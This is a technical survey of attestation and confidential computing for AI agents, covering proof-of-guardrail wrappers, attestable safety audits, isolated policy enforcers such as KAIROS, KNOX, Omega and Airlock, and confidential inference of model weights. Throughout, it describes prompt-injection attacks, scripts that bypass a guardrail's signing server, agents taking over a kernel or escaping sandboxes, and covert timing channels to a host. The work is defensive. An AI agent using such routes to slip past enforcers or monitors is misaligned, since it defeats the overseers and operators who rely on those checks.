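The shop knows what its guardrail's measurement stands for because it built the guardrail, but a stranger who asks a company's agent for investment advice lacks that knowledge. The company may promise that a guardrail checks every answer, but it controls the machine and could switch the guardrail off without anyone noticing. Attesting the whole agent wouldn't help much, because the user would need to see the agent's code and prompts to interpret the measurement, and the company wants to keep them secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this as a basic limit of attestation.

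*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by attesting only the guardrail and the code around it, which are public, while the agent stays private.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

The public part is a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings and relays everything that goes into or out of the agent. The process has five steps:

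1. The developer loads the wrapper into an enclave, and the platform records its measurement.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent as data, which doesn't change the measurement.
3. When a question arrives, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to the question, the agent's tool calls and the answer.
4. The wrapper hashes the question together with the answer, and the platform signs a report containing that hash and the measurement.
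5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the public wrapper, and recomputes the hash from the question and answer on the screen.

The user can tell from the signature and measurement which program produced the hash. Anyone can read that program's source code and confirm that it hashes an answer only after the guardrail has processed it. If the hash matches, the answer must have gone through the guardrail. This holds whatever the agent contains, as long as the agent can't tamper with the wrapper, so the developer can keep the agent's prompts secret and change them daily without changing the measurement. The design doesn't hide the conversation from the developer, whose account usually relays the messages anyway.

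Sahara AI's project web page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explains how a user can do the checks offline, but it gives an expected measurement only for the application code. A careful user would also check the signed report's hash of the whole enclave image, since a dishonest developer might alter the operating system without changing the application. The user also needs a trustworthy program to run the checks. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) counts that program as part of the trusted computing base, so a user who runs a script supplied by the developer is still trusting the developer.

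### What the demonstration signs

Jin and colleagues built their prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and reply to people on messaging services. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the language model. The agent can reach the model only through a proxy inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail to whatever passes through. In the demonstration, people talk to the agent on Telegram and can ask it to attest an answer.

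The demonstration's reports are weaker than the design requires because their hash covers the answer but not the question. A dishonest developer could take an attested "Yes, that is fairly safe" from a conversation about savings accounts and show it to someone who had asked about a new cryptocurrency. Including the question in the hash would prevent this and let the user rule out replay by putting a challenge in the question.

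The agent's answer can also differ from the signed text. To get a report, the agent sends its intended answer to a small attestation server in the enclave, then writes its reply to the user. In the paper's example conversation, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a new token. The agent advises against it and claims that the report contains that exact response. But the visible advice begins "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The meaning is the same here but might not always be, so the user should rely only on the signed text. A statement in the chat that the answer is verified is not proof, because the language model wrote it.

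### Tampering, delay and cost

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering, and the user's checks caught every attempt:

| Tampering | What the check found | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the report | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the answer | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

Any correct use of hashes and signatures should give these results, so the tests mainly show that the software does its checks properly. The tests don't include an agent that tries to bypass the guardrail from inside the enclave.

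Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25 to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues attribute this to encryption and to the proxies that a Nitro Enclave needs because it has no network connection. Their test on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, shows the delay per answer most clearly. The guardrail in that test was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

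| Step | With the enclave | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms |
| Running the guardrail | 547 ms | 421 ms |
| Producing the report | 98 ms | – |
| Total | 3,473 ms | 2,471 ms |

The user therefore waits about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, an increase of 41%. Checking the report takes another 5 milliseconds. The extra second is a rough estimate, because answer times in the enclave had a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. The prototype also shows nothing until the whole answer is ready.

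A slow guardrail can add more delay than the enclave. The researchers also tested Loki, a program that picks out factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web. With Loki, the total time was 22.9 seconds inside the enclave and 17.9 seconds outside it, where fact-checking took 16 seconds.

The paper puts the hourly cost of the enclave machine at 18.5 times that of an ordinary one, but the two machines are very different sizes. The enclave ran on an m5.xlarge, which AWS rents for 19.2 cents an hour, and the paper compares it with a t3.micro at 1.04 cents. AWS's *Amazon EC2 T3 Instances* lists the t3.micro with two virtual processors and 1 gigabyte of memory. The m5.xlarge has four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M5 Instances*. A t3.xlarge has the same number of virtual processors and as much memory as the m5.xlarge and costs 16.7 cents an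 hour, so the enclave machine costs about 1.15 times as much as an ordinary one of the same size. AWS charges nothing extra for the enclave.

Some developers would have to rent a more expensive machine to use Nitro Enclaves, because AWS doesn't offer them on T3 machines and requires at least four virtual processors on hosts with Intel or AMD chips. The enclave must also keep all its software, including a Linux kernel, in memory. A developer who moved a small agent from a t3.micro to an m5.xlarge would pay about $140 a month instead of $8. A developer who already rented an m5.xlarge would pay nothing more, but the enclave would take some of the machine's processors and memory.

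### The outside model and the private agent

In the ToxicChat test, the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 outside the enclave through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models. The measurement covers the code that sends the text and acts on the verdict, but not the model's weights. If the host swapped in a weaker model, or a program that labeled everything safe, every report would still pass the user's checks.

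Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but they leave the user to decide whether to trust that service. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the services that route requests to models in attested enclaves. That would protect a request on its way to the model, but the machine that holds the weights would need its own attestation.

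The private agent poses a more serious problem, because the wrapper loads it after the measurement. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might stop the guardrail or change its code in memory. The agent might also bypass the guardrail without tampering with it, because the attestation server signs any text it receives. A developer could hide a script in the agent that sends this server an answer the guardrail has not checked. Unless the wrapper blocked the script, the user would get a genuine report with the right measurement for that answer.

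The proposed remedy is to make the wrapper accept only prompts and other text that can't be executed, and to fix any flaws in the wrapper that an agent could exploit. In *ClawGuard*, a company post about the prototype, Jin likewise says that the assurance depends on nobody being able to run arbitrary commands in the enclave. He calls the system a research prototype and lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

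The remedy suits an agent whose only secret is its prompts. If the secret is in its code, the developer might confine that code in a Wasm sandbox inside the enclave, with host functions that connect it only to the guardrail. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes another option, in which a language model in an enclave reads the private code and scores its safety. Attestation then ties the score to the code's hash. The user wouldn't need to see the code but would have to trust the language model's review, which could miss a well-hidden script.

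Even with the remedy, a valid report doesn't mean the answer is safe. The guardrail can make mistakes, and a developer can look for ways around it by studying the public code.

### Proving that a model passed a test

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address a different question, which is whether the model answering a user is the one that got a certain score on a safety test. The model's owner doesn't want to give its weights to the auditor. The auditor doesn't want to give the test to the owner, who could train the model on the questions. An enclave lets them run the test without either seeing the other's secrets:

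1. The enclave starts from a public image and creates an encryption key. The owner and the auditor both check its attestation.
2. The owner sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, in case either party's code is malicious, and produces a single overall score.
4. The enclave signs a report that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. It publishes the report in a public log and shuts down.
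5. To serve users, the owner loads the model into a new enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the report. The new enclave signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The paper's pseudocode for the fourth step leaves the score out of the signed data, although according to the text the report covers it. An implementation should include the score, because otherwise someone could publish a false score beside a genuine report.

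Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on AWS Nitro Enclaves with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They compressed its weights to 4 bits each to fit in the available memory and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Smaller machine with 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
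| The enclave's machine with all 8 cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the cost of the design as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure matches the price of the smaller machine without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of the graphics processor. Most of this difference comes from running a language model on ordinary processor cores. The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it cost roughly twice as much because, as in the guardrail test, it needed a larger machine.

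At 1.84 tokens a second, a 100-token answer takes nearly a minute, which is tolerable for an overnight test but too slow for a conversation. This speed also suggests that moving Llama Guard 3, another 8-billion-parameter model, into Jin and colleagues' enclave would make their system much slower, even though a verdict is only a few words long.

Compression makes the score harder to interpret. The design lets an owner prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, test the compressed one, and offer its score as an approximation for the full one. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to both compression and a difference in how much text each setup could process. The share of toxic answers was 2.4% for the compressed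 model and 2.6% for the full one, a difference of one answer in 500. The MMLU results suggest that a user should ask for a test of the version in use.

Graphics processors with a protected mode should remove most of the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected it to fall to as little as five times that of ordinary inference. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attested tests and individual answers on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. This added less than 11% to the time for common operations, not counting the slowdown from the enclave itself. Hashing a large dataset record by record from disk added much more, lengthening one calculation from 332 minutes to 577. The method can also include the earlier conversation in the signed data, which would help with the investment agent because an answer such as "yes, all of it" means little without the messages before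 it.

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described confidential tests of this kind as limited to a small language model and in need of much greater efficiency for the largest ones. In November, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reported what it calls the first live use on a company's private model with a closed benchmark. The testers ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 enclave, using private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. They also ran a test with Singapore's AI safety institute on harmful content in the local context. The MLCommons test ran in an enclave in Google's own cloud, so the secrecy of the questions depended on the enclave keeping out Google, whose model was being tested.

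### Which proof to ask for

A test result is more useful to someone choosing a model, such as a regulator or hospital that wants evidence of how often it gives harmful answers. The result stays valid while the model and its setup stay the same, but it is weak evidence about any single answer. A model that gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the test prompts can still give one to the next user. If the owner retrains the model, the hash changes and the auditor has to repeat the test. Adding a new system prompt or tools may change the model's behaviour without changing its hash.

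Proof that a guardrail ran is more useful to someone about to act on a particular answer, especially if the agent changes often, because the developer can replace the model and rewrite the prompts without repeating an audit. But the user learns nothing about how good the agent is and has to judge the guardrail separately. Jin and colleagues expect most people to rely on experts' opinions about which public guardrails are best.

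The shop could combine the two if its payment company wanted proof that the guardrail had approved each refund. The 200-dollar rule doesn't need to be secret, so the shop can publish the rule module and the wrapper around it. For each refund, the wrapper would produce a signed report covering the request and the payment instruction. The fraud classifier has to stay secret, so an auditor could test it in an enclave on past fraud cases and publish its score with the hash of its weights. Each refund report would include the same hash, so the payment company could look up the score.

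The payment company could then confirm that the published rules and the tested classifier had approved the exact instruction it received. It still couldn't tell whether the request was true, because a complaint invented by an intruder in the host application would also get a genuine report.

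## Separating the policy enforcer from the agent and its host

A signed report can show the payment company that the shop's guardrail approved a refund, but it doesn't stop anyone from paying a refund that the guardrail refused. The policy enforcer is the component that runs the policy logic and carries out its verdicts. Those verdicts are binding only if the enforcer holds something the action needs, such as the payment credential or the only network connection.

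### What the enforcer has to hold

Running the shop's rule module in an enclave does little good if the agent's program keeps the payment credential, because an intruder who controls that program can ignore a refusal or skip the check. Suppose instead that the payment company accepts only requests signed with a private key. The enclave holds the server's only copy of the key and signs only refunds that the rules allow. Even an intruder who controls both the agent and the host platform then needs the enclave's signature, because the payment company checks it on its own computers.

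A signing key is safer than a password that goes out with every request, because the key never leaves the enclave. In the Airlock paper, Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a service may leak such a password in its response, for example by repeating the request's headers. An agent that reads the response would then have the password.

Some actions need no credential. An agent can send customers' addresses to a stranger's web server with only a network connection, so the enforcer must control the agent's only connection. A hostile host could add a second one, and preventing that takes something like Airlock's modified firmware. To stop an agent from deleting files, the enforcer must control the storage. An agent can also do harm by talking, for example by promising a customer a 2,000-dollar refund. To prevent that, the enforcer would also have to relay the agent's messages.

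### Three places to put the enforcer

| Placement | If the agent takes over its own operating system | If the host's administrator is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer on the host, agent in a container or ordinary virtual machine | The enforcer still works, unless the agent escapes to the host | The administrator can change the policy and copy the credential |
| Enforcer and agent in one confidential VM | The agent can take over the enforcer | The enforcer still works |
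| Enforcer and agent in separate confidential VMs | The enforcer still works | The enforcer still works |

The last column assumes that someone checks the attestation and that the administrator doesn't simply shut the enforcer down.

KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, places the enforcer on the host, where it monitors the boundary of the agent's virtual machine. It doesn't matter whether the agent used a tool, typed a command or wrote a script, because all three produce the same kinds of file and network operations at that boundary.

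The enforcer can release an operation, refuse it or hold it. When it holds a file change, the agent continues with a private copy of the file, while a held network request waits in a proxy. In one example, a web page leads an agent to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The enforcer can't determine whether the script is harmless, so it holds the change. When the agent later saves a new version, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The enforcer refuses that request, and a language model that reviews held operations then discards the script.

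In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in text an agent reads, KAIROS reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as without protection. It completed only 42.7% under a stricter version that refused every action the policy neither clearly allowed nor clearly prohibited. The enforcer added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

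Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which ensures that every operation goes through the enforcer, from authorization, which decides which operations to allow. The enforcer's location affects only confinement. Moving KAIROS into an enclave would protect it from the host's administrator but would not improve its decisions.

### KNOX: a policy for each task

In KNOX, which Duddu and colleagues published in October 2026, the enforcer runs in the same Intel TDX virtual machine as the agent, while the models run on an H100 GPU. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. In these sandboxes, a regulator wants evidence of how an agent behaves, but the company wants to keep its model's weights secret.

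KNOX writes a new policy for every task:

1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, in order.
2. KNOX turns this list into a policy manifest. The manifest also gives the system calls and files the tools need, the regulations that apply, and conditions for stopping, such as a time limit.
3. Another language model, the executor, carries out the task. Only the executor reads web pages, emails and other material in which an attacker may have hidden instructions.
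4. A monitor compares each tool call with the next one in the manifest. It allows the call only if the tool, its parameters and its place in the order all match.
5. The monitor adds the call and its verdict to a record.

Each entry in the record contributes to a running hash, and the hardware signs the final value. A regulator can recompute the hash to detect a missing, altered or reordered entry, and can check which model weights produced the results without seeing the weights themselves.

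If a customer asked the shop to refund 150 dollars on order 1042, the manifest might list an order lookup followed by a refund of that amount on that order. An instruction hidden in the receipt couldn't redirect the money to another order, because the parameters wouldn't match the manifest. But if the customer wrote only that a lamp had arrived broken, the planner couldn't know the amount before the lookup, and exact matching would block a legitimate refund.

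Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions. This would be a problem for a shop serving customers, but they argue that it matters less in a test environment, where regulators can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready.

#### What the monitor caught

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three executor models and simulated tools that returned placeholder responses. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the manifest and allowed every call that followed it. An exact comparison should always give this result, so the test provides little evidence about whether the manifests were good.

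The monitor can't see system calls that a tool makes while running. On 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped only 74% of unauthorized actions. Adding Linux filters that restrict each task's system calls and file access raised this to 100%. But the hardware's signed report doesn't directly cover those filters, so a regulator can't tell from it whether KNOX installed them. The paper suggests adding the filters to the measurement in future work.

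Regulations are harder to check than tool calls. KNOX uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure of personal data complies with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, or the US health privacy law, HIPAA. The judge's accuracy varied with the executor whose actions it was judging:

| Executor | Forbidden disclosures blocked | Permitted disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% |
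| Gemma 3 12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 90% |

With Gemma, the monitor let through nearly one in five forbidden disclosures. The paper's claim that the monitor prevents any deviation therefore holds for the exact checks but not for the regulations.

KNOX's checks, hashes and signatures added less than 1% to the running time, typically a few dozen milliseconds. This figure excludes the time the judge model takes to run and the slowdown from the enclaves. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which the enclave slowdown was below 7%.

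The security argument assumes that an attacker can only plant text in what the executor reads. If the executor took over the guest kernel, it could probably alter the monitor too, and the hardware would sign whatever record the altered monitor produced.

### Omega: privilege levels within one virtual machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (December 2025) describes Omega, which tries to solve this problem without a second virtual machine (VM). AMD's SEV-SNP can divide a confidential VM into privilege levels. The processor's table of memory pages records which levels may use each page, so software at a lower level can't read or change a higher level's memory.

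Omega runs a small trusted monitor at the highest level, the policy engine and agent-management code at the next, and the agents and language model below them. An agent has no network access of its own. To use a tool or contact another agent, it must send a request to the level above, which checks it against the policy. An agent that took over everything at its own level would still have to get past the policy engine.

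The prototype, however, doesn't include this separation. The researchers tested Omega without the privilege levels. Based on the time the processor takes to switch between levels, they estimated that switching would take up at most 0.03% of the running time. Nobody has tested whether the complete system would contain a hostile agent. As tested, Omega offers the same kind of protection as KNOX, in which software alone separates the agent from the enforcer.

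Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine for efficiency. In its evaluation, a confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start, and the reported limit is roughly 500 per server. Sharing a machine used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential VMs needed. These savings matter for a cloud service that starts thousands of agents on demand, but hardly at all for a business running only one.

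Omega translates its policies into Rego and evaluates them with Open Policy Agent, the same tool that compiles the shop's rules. A policy can limit which tools an agent calls, with what arguments and how often. A check took 39.8 milliseconds on average, less than 2.5% of the time a language model request took.

The researchers tried five kinds of attack, including one that tricks an agent into buying two guitars instead of one. The attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without a policy and never with one. However, the researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind. For one kind of attack, the protection was a permission prompt, which works only if the user notices the problem and refuses.

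The policies also didn't fully restore the agent's usefulness. The best of three language models made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions and 71.2% under attack. Enforcing the policies raised its accuracy under attack to 81%, partly because the model could try something else after a refusal.

### Airlock: separate virtual machines for agent and enforcer

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock, published in November 2026, in response to incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes and virtual machines. They assume that the agent may control its whole virtual machine, including the kernel, and may work with a hostile host. The enforcer, which they call the supervisor, therefore runs in its own confidential VM and holds the policies, the credentials and the connections to the network and disk.

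The agent's machine has only two devices for reaching the outside, a socket for network traffic and a file system. The supervisor's machine operates both. To keep the host from adding another route, Airlock modifies Arm's trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor:

1. Each virtual machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its measurement.
2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the measurements are right.
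3. It creates a block of memory that only those two machines can use.
4. It removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and prevents the machine from sharing more.

Neither the agent nor the host can change the policies afterwards. The supervisor's attestation report covers the policies, so a remote party can check that the agent is confined before sending a credential.

#### Network and file access

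When the agent opens a connection, a small program in its virtual machine passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against a list, then opens the connection from its own machine. The agent has only fake credentials. If the destination is on the approved list, the supervisor replaces the fake credential with the real one as it forwards the request.

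A hostile agent can take over the small program and send the supervisor arbitrary messages, but it gains little because the supervisor treats every message from that machine as untrusted.

These checks wouldn't enforce the shop's 200-dollar limit. An agent with permission to contact the payment company could request 2,000 dollars, and the supervisor would add the real credential. To enforce the limit, the shop would have to run its guardrail in the supervisor's machine and let only the guardrail use the credential.

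File access works similarly. The supervisor's machine controls the disk and checks each request against a list of paths the agent may read or write. Ordinary Linux filters inside the agent's machine can also restrict the agent, but an agent that took over the kernel could switch them off. It still couldn't reach the checks in the supervisor's machine, which apply to every program in the agent's machine, even those with root access.

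#### A log that survives a break-in

Airlock records the agent's connections and file operations, together with the policies in force. It combines the reads and writes of each open file into one entry to keep the log short. The supervisor's machine sends these records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones.

A new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine. File operations go ahead immediately, and their records follow about every two seconds. Even when nothing happens, the log sends a signal every ten seconds so that an auditor can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

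If an agent breaks into the supervisor's machine, it can use the credentials and write false entries, but it can't alter what the ledger already holds. It may be able to hide file operations and unencrypted traffic from the last few seconds before the break-in. Long batches of records may also lose detail, because each ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes. When records are left out, the entry gives their number, and the full versions exist only on the machine the agent now controls.

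The log doesn't stop an administrator from returning the shop's refund count to an earlier value by restoring an old disk. Abdollahi and colleagues have built a prototype that uses the same ledger to detect this, and the shop could keep a similar ledger in its office.

#### What Airlock doesn't cover

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, shutdown by the host, and harmful use of services that the policy allows. Airlock reduces the ways an agent and a hostile host can secretly exchange information, but some remain. For example, the agent's machine still has to read certain device settings from the host, and it could encode a message in the pattern or timing of those reads.

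The design's security also depends on the supervisor's machine handling hostile requests correctly. The changes to Arm's firmware total only 629 lines, but that machine runs a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor and the programs that serve the two devices. That is too much code to meet Anderson's size requirement for a reference monitor. Even so, the agent has much less to attack than it would if it shared an operating system with the supervisor.

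The shop couldn't use Airlock on its rented AMD server. Abdollahi and colleagues write that porting it to Intel or AMD processors would need the manufacturers' cooperation and would be harder with AMD's design.

#### The cost in speed

The researchers measured Airlock on a small development board, a Radxa Rock 5B+, with software that emulates Arm CCA, and they call the results a best-effort approximation.

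When the host relayed signals between the two virtual machines, a round trip took a median of 38.5 microseconds. Airlock's firmware delivers the signals directly, mainly to improve security by keeping the host out of the exchange, and this also reduced the median to 9.9 microseconds.

Large transfers were affected more, with socket throughput 51–70% lower than between two processes in the same virtual machine. The slowest result was still 4.1 gigabits a second, and the board's network port can handle only 2.5, so the port would usually limit outside traffic first. Very short messages were 12% faster than within the same virtual machine.

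Most file operations took no more than 14% longer. The exception was a program that waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, and its median delay was 2.5 times as long. A guardrail that saves its refund count before each payment works the same way, but at ten refunds an hour the shop would not notice the delay.

The researchers also ran 12 agent tasks six times each, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the language model:

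| Setup | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Agent and supervisor in one confidential VM | 85.7 s |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 s |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 s |

Separating the two therefore added 7%, and the ledger another 4%. The 7% is rough because the agent took a different number of steps on each run. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster under Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to need fewer steps. Local work, which excludes waiting for the model and other outside services, took 28% longer per step. Most of the ledger's delay came from the wait before each new connection, which averaged about a quarter of a second.

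### AgenTEE: separating owners from one another

AgenTEE, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in April 2026, also uses several confidential VMs, but it uses them to separate components whose owners may not trust one another. It runs an agent on a user's own device, such as a phone, with the agent's code, the language model and any third-party applications each in their own VM. The model's owner can't read the agent's secret prompts, the agent's owner can't copy the model's weights, and the device's operating system can read neither.

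AgenTEE has no policy enforcer. Its virtual machines cannot read one another's secrets, but nothing in the design restricts what the agent may ask an application to do. If the shop adopted AgenTEE, the payment application could hold the credential in its own virtual machine and apply the refund rules before using it. The payment application would then be the enforcer, and the agent could not bypass it.

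The AgenTEE evaluation used a similar board with the same emulation of CCA. It tested two small language models, the larger with 1 billion parameters, and two simple agents, a chatbot and a travel planner. Answers took less than 5.15% longer than when the agent and model ran as ordinary processes, and less than 2.53% longer than when they ran in two ordinary virtual machines. About half the slowdown or more therefore usually came from using virtual machines at all.

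These tests covered only the exchange between agent and model. The board took between one and a half and eight minutes to produce an answer, so even a noticeable delay in communication would have added little to the total time. With a faster processor or a GPU, the same delay would be a larger share of the total.

### Which results can be compared

The published overheads can't show which system is fastest, because each compares a different pair of setups.

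| System | Hardware | Compared with | Added time | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock | Board that emulates Arm CCA | The same software in one confidential VM | 7% per task, 11% with the ledger | The cost of the confidential VM itself |
| AgenTEE | Similar board | Ordinary processes | Under 5.15% per answer | Third-party applications; any policy check |
| KNOX | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | The same models in the same enclaves | Under 1% | The enclaves; the judge model's own time |
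| Omega | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Ordinary virtual machines, or containers | 7% or 36% per turn | Privilege levels; time to compute measurements |

Airlock and AgenTEE have the most similar setups, with the same research group, the same emulator and nearly the same board, but their overhead figures measure different changes. Airlock's 7% is the overhead of moving from one confidential VM to two, while AgenTEE's figure includes the move from ordinary processes to confidential VMs. Their language models also differ. Airlock's tasks spent most of their time waiting for a large model on OpenAI's servers, while AgenTEE's tasks spent most of theirs computing on the board.

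Omega's 36% overhead includes the GPU slowdown from confidential mode, which KNOX's 1% leaves out, so the two figures don't show that Omega is slower. Omega was 5–20% faster per turn than a setup with a separate confidential VM for each agent.

Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. Airlock's 38.5 and 9.9 microseconds come from the same board and test, so they are good evidence that direct signalling is faster on that board, even if a processor with real CCA hardware would give different times. The same applies to Airlock's results with and without the ledger.

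The security results of KAIROS (2.7%), Omega (zero) and KNOX (perfect blocking of tool calls) can't be ranked because they come from different attacks, tools and policies of different strictness. None of the three tests had an agent attack the enforcer's own operating system, which is the threat that separate virtual machines are meant to stop. Abdollahi and colleagues argue from Airlock's design that it would withstand such an attack, but their experiments measure only its speed.

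## Keeping model weights secret while they are in use

The shop's fraud classifier has to stay secret, unlike its refund rules. Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit, but a processor needs them decrypted to run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models. Confidential inference confines the decrypted weights to an enclave, which gets the decryption key only after passing attestation.

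Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a service. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. Their design assumes that the model's owner, its users and the company running the machine don't trust one another.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

On a server with a GPU, the procedure goes like this:

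1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The owner can now keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts a confidential VM from an image that contains a loader, the inference software and the GPU driver. The image contains no secrets.
3. The VM creates a temporary key pair and collects two signed reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. The processor's report includes the temporary public key.
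4. The VM sends the reports and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the reports, recovers the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key, so that only this VM can read the reply.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.
7. The model starts answering requests.

In the fifth step, the service releases the key. It must first check both reports, because otherwise a genuine confidential VM might pass the weights to a GPU whose protection is switched off.

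The read-only disk described earlier detects changes to the classifier but doesn't hide it, so the shop should encrypt the weights before putting them there. The office program that sends the payment credential can also release the key to decrypt them.

AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can encrypt only about 69 GB as a single message, so the owner of a larger model has to split it into pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, since a leak of that key would expose them all.

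The same procedure lets an owner send a model to a customer's own data centre. In a reference design from NVIDIA, the customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what the system may log. The owner keeps control of the weights but can't see the customer's data.

### Who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

| Where it runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
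|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | It may already support the provider's enclaves | Anyone who can edit its access policy can decrypt the weights |
| A server that the model's owner controls | The cloud provider can't change the policy | The owner has to build and secure the service, including its attestation checks |
| The enclave itself | The key never leaves protected memory | The enclave may lose the key when it stops |

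The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can add a line to the policy, download the encrypted weights and decrypt them without attacking the enclave. The provider could do the same. The shop's office program is an example of the second option.

The owner should log every key release, wherever the key service runs. A model server needs the key only when it loads the weights, so the owner of an especially sensitive model can disconnect the key service the rest of the time.

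The owner also has to remove old enclave images from the policy, or a withdrawn version with a known flaw could still get the key. Changing the key later does not protect encrypted copies that someone has already stolen, because the thief can store them for years in case the old key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable.

### Which code could export the weights

Attestation shows which code received the key, but it doesn't limit what that code does with the weights. The loader and the inference software have to read them. Any library loaded into the same process, such as PyTorch, can read them too, as can the guest's Linux kernel and GPU driver.

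A bug in any of these could expose the weights. The host carries all the VM's network traffic, so code that mistakenly writes the weights to an unencrypted connection reveals them to the host. An attacker might trigger such a bug with a malformed prompt or a damaged model file. The host can also pose as an outside server and send malicious replies to the programs in the enclave that look up network addresses or fetch keys.

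Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the model needs. The loader can be generic because the weights arrive as data, so one image can serve many models and may rarely need changing. That makes a careful audit more worthwhile. Optional code, such as a plug-in that converts documents to text, doesn't need access to the weights, so an operator could run it in a Wasm sandbox inside the enclave.

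All the parties need to inspect the source code, and it also matters who builds the image. Users can't rule out hidden code that copies their prompts if the model's owner builds it alone, and the owner can't rule out code that copies the weights if the cloud provider builds it. Reproducible builds solve this. Where they aren't feasible, the parties can use a binary analysis tool such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with its source, but this is a weaker check because a small malicious change could escape notice.

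### How a GPU joins the enclave

A confidential VM protects the processor's memory, but a GPU is a separate device with its own memory and can't read the VM's encrypted pages. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the H100, a Hopper GPU, instead receives data through bounce buffers, which are areas of ordinary memory that the host can read. The driver in the VM encrypts a piece of the weights with a key it shares with the GPU and writes the encrypted piece to a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

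The H100 divides its memory into a protected region and an unprotected one. Weights in the protected region are unencrypted, but hardware blocks the host from reading them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but all the encrypted channels it lists are connections between components. The GPU also disables detailed performance measurements in protected mode, because precise timings could leak information.

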